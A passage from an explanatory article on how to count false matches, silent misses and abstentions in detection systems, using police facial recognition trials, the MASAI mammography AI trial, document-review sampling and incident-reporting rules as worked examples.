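Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before any recall. It covers 3,203,754 vehicles and was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. EcoloAuto reports that NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents. NHTSA closed the braking investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

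### How the denominator changes an error rate

Even when people notice and count every false match, the error rate depends on what they divide the count by. Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition from June to October 2026. Cameras on or near marked vans compared the faces of passers-by with photographs of people the police were looking for.

According to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and gave 292 alerts, of which 9 were wrong. The police published this as an error rate of 0.00065%. The table also gives the figures after three months, as reported in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*.

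| Period | Faces | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | Over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

Both percentages are correct. Someone who walks past the camera and isn't on the list has about a 1 in 153,000 chance of setting off a false alert. An officer who receives an alert has about a 1 in 32 chance of approaching the wrong person. The officer needs the second figure, which is 1 minus precision. Only one of the 83 alerts in the last two months was wrong, but with so few errors the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

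False alerts make up a larger share of all alerts in a crowd with few wanted people, even if the system performs just as well on each face. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and gave 15 alerts. If it made false alerts at its usual rate per face, about 1.5 of the 15, or 10%, would have been false.

Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls the 0.00065% a "false match rate", a term that technical standards use for the error rate per comparison. The system compares each face with every photograph on the list. If the list had 2,000 photographs, the same nine mistakes would give an even better-sounding rate of about 1 in 300 million comparisons.

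Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed a different denominator, the 122 people arrested, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). He argued that the error rate will be known only when they have all been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. Convictions help to show whether the arrests were justified, but not whether the alerts named the right people, because the software can correctly identify someone whom a court later acquits.

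The police commissioner said each of the nine false alerts led to a conversation and none to an arrest. The people stopped could tell the officers they had the wrong person. But the published results don't include how many people on the list walked past without setting off an alert, so they give no estimate of recall. The police also delete the data from every face that doesn't produce an alert, which protects people's privacy but prevents anyone from checking those faces for misses later.

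### Planting test cases

One way to measure misses is to plant cases with known answers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage of 401 actors, extras and police cadets who had walked through the crowd during five real police deployments in 2022. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge to record every walk past the cameras. The laboratory later ran the video through Corsight's software, with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist.

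At a threshold of 55, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks past the cameras. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, it gave a false alert for about 1 in 5,700 people who weren't on it.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge got a much lower result when paid actors took part in a test for Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software. At the same threshold, the system recognised only 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Conditions may explain part of the gap, since the laboratory's footage came from sunny days in London. Even in that footage, the share recognised varied between 84% and 93% depending on the place and date.

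The difference greatly affects estimates of misses. Essex Police list 16 deployments on their website with a total of 145 alerts, none recorded as incorrect. If all 145 were right and recall was 89%, about 163 people on the watchlist walked past and the system missed 18 of them. If recall was 50.7%, the published results would be the same, but about 286 walked past and the system missed 141.

Essex Police paused deployments after receiving the Cambridge study, which found that the system was also more likely to recognise Black participants than others. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains how the force then chose to keep the threshold at 55. The force's scientific adviser said that lowering the threshold to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, and that this was not necessarily worthwhile.

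The percentage increase in correct identifications is larger than the one in false alerts, but it applies to far fewer people. The 16 deployments scanned an average of about 17,600 faces each. If 18 of those people were on the watchlist, 1.7% more identifications would mean 0.3 more people identified per deployment. If the false-alert figure applied to everyone else, it would mean about 40 more false alerts. That number would fall to about five if the adviser's figure came from a watchlist of 18,000 and Essex used one of about 2,200. Either way, there would be many more new false alerts than new correct ones.

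Airports plant test cases in a similar way. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener doesn't report it, the software records a miss and reveals that the threat was fictional. This gives a hit rate for each screener without anyone carrying a weapon through the airport. But it can't show whether the X-ray machine would have registered a real weapon, because the software adds the picture after the scan. To check that, someone has to send a physical test object through the machine.

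Planted cases can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding fictional weapons means screeners see weapons more often, which probably helps them find real ones. The hit rate on planted cases may therefore overstate the share of real weapons that screeners would find if the airport stopped planting them.

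### Waiting for misses to appear

Operators can sometimes find misses by following up cases where the system found nothing. This works fairly well in breast cancer screening, because many missed tumours eventually cause symptoms. Doctors use the term "interval cancer" for a cancer that appears between a clear screening and the next one.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In January 2026, *The Lancet* published the results after two years of follow-up.

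| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening wrongly flagged about 1.5% of healthy women in each group.

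Most of the rise in recall from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have been tumours that would have gone unnoticed for years or never caused harm. Similar tumours in the group without AI would not appear in either row. Comparing later screening rounds would help, because if the software mainly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find.

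Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses. Some tumours start growing after the scan, so there was nothing to miss. Others are visible on the scan but grow so slowly that they cause no symptoms within two years, so these misses go uncounted. Radiologists can separate the first group from real misses by rereading the old scans, preferably mixed with scans of healthy women so that the readers don't know which scans to suspect.

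Follow-up is harder for a gun detector, because a missed gun may never come to anyone's attention. Police could do some follow-up for face recognition. When officers arrest someone on the watchlist without the system's help, they could check whether that person had recently walked past one of the cameras. Essex Police keep video of the area for up to 31 days, so they could make such checks within that time.

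### Sampling what the system did not flag

A more direct method is to examine a random sample of the inputs that the system did not flag. Lawyers regularly do this when they search large collections of documents for a court case. They use the term "elusion rate" for the share of unflagged documents that are relevant.

Suppose a search finds 1,800 relevant documents and leaves 100,000 unflagged. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,500 of those and find 3 relevant ones. The estimates are

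missed documents = 100,000 × 3/1,500 = 200

recall = 1,800 / (1,800 + 200) = 90%

The search missed one relevant document in ten, even though its elusion rate was only 0.2%, meaning that 99.8% of the unflagged documents were irrelevant.

Three is a small number to base an estimate on. A true average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 relevant documents per sample of this size could plausibly produce a count of three. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41 to 584 missed documents, and recall of between 75% and 98%. These ranges narrow slowly as the sample grows.

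| Documents sampled | Relevant ones found | Estimated recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3 | 90% | 75% to 98% |
| 6,000 | 12 | 90% | 84% to 95% |
| 24,000 | 48 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

Even if the first 1,500 contained nothing relevant, the search could still have missed as many as 200 documents.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they recognise only 80% of the relevant documents in the sample, the true number missed is about 250 and recall is 88%. Reviewers can make better use of their time by sampling more heavily among documents that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. They then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, and they still need to sample the lowest-scoring documents, because a relevant document can score close to zero.

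A company could apply the same method to its chatbot by having someone who knows the documents take a random sample of the questions for which the search found nothing and look for the answers by hand. Unlike a set of test queries, this can reveal a missing folder that nobody at the company thought to ask about.

Sampling works poorly when misses are very rare. In the earlier gun detector example, one of the 9,900 unflagged clips showed a gun. A random sample of 1,500 clips has only a 15% chance of including that clip, so the operator would learn more from tests with a replica gun.

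### What a report should contain

A useful report gives a number for each of the five outcomes, what the number was divided by and how people established it.

| Outcome | What to report | Divide by | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match | Reports that a check confirmed | All reports, with unchecked ones listed separately | The result of each check |
| False match | Reports that a check disproved | All reports, and separately all inputs with nothing to find | The result of each check, and complaints |
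| Correct null | Nulls that a review confirmed | All nulls reviewed | Random sampling |
| Silent miss | An estimate with a confidence interval | All things that were present | Planted cases, follow-up or sampling |
| Abstention | The number for each reason, the waiting time and what the fallback decided | All inputs | The system's log and the records of whoever took over |

The report should also state the threshold, the software version and the conditions, because a change in any of them can make last year's figures useless for predicting this year's. Where possible, it should count physical events as well as outputs, since a car may miss the same pedestrian in 20 successive frames.

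Abstentions need their own row because an operator can otherwise leave errors out of the figures. Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, abstains on 200 and gets 20 of the other 800 wrong, a selective risk of 2.5%. If the person who takes over gets 30 of the 200 wrong, the system and the person together make 50 errors, or 5% of all inputs. A report that gives only the selective risk omits the person's 30 errors.

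For each deployment, Essex Police publish the number of alerts, incorrect alerts and faces scanned, and the size of the watchlist. This is more than many operators publish, but it doesn't include an estimate of misses. Essex Police also say that the system now rejects images whose quality is too low, but they don't say how many. The system can't find a person whose watchlist photograph it has rejected, so the number of rejections matters as much as the number of alerts.

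The same figures show why unchecked alerts need a separate count. Of the 145 alerts in the 16 deployments, officers recorded a correct intervention for 118 and an incorrect one for 1. The other 26 led to no intervention but are still listed as correct, presumably because an operator compared the two images and thought they matched. The deployment with the incorrect intervention lists no incorrect alerts.

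The force's totals are also inconsistent. It reports four false alerts in more than 108,000 faces over 76 deployments, but the 16 deployments on its list add up to about 281,000 faces. Four in 108,000 is one in 27,000, which is worse than the rate of less than one in 57,000 given on the same page for its threshold. The page also equates one in 57,000 with 0.2%, when it is about 0.002%. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a later company announcement of 353,000 faces without a false match. This suggests that the real rate may be low, but outsiders can't calculate it reliably while the published face counts conflict.

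Incident-reporting rules are generally triggered by harm, so they miss most of the outcomes needed to count both kinds of error. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which produced the crash reports behind the Tesla visibility investigation, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use shortly before impact. It doesn't require a report when a car misses a hazard but the driver avoids it, or when a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there and no crash follows. It also doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

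Both rules can bring dangerous failures to a regulator's attention, but neither can show how common those failures are. Abstentions go largely unreported under these rules, because a takeover request or a call for remote help that ends safely doesn't count as a crash.

Regulators could fill part of this gap without asking for a report on every drive. For example, they could require a manufacturer to draw a random sample of drives in low sun, fog or dust and have reviewers determine from the video when the cameras could no longer see properly. The manufacturer would then report how often the car warned the driver at those times, how long the warning took, and how often the car gave a warning in clear conditions. Unlike a list of crashes, the sample would include drives on which the car failed to warn the driver but did not crash.
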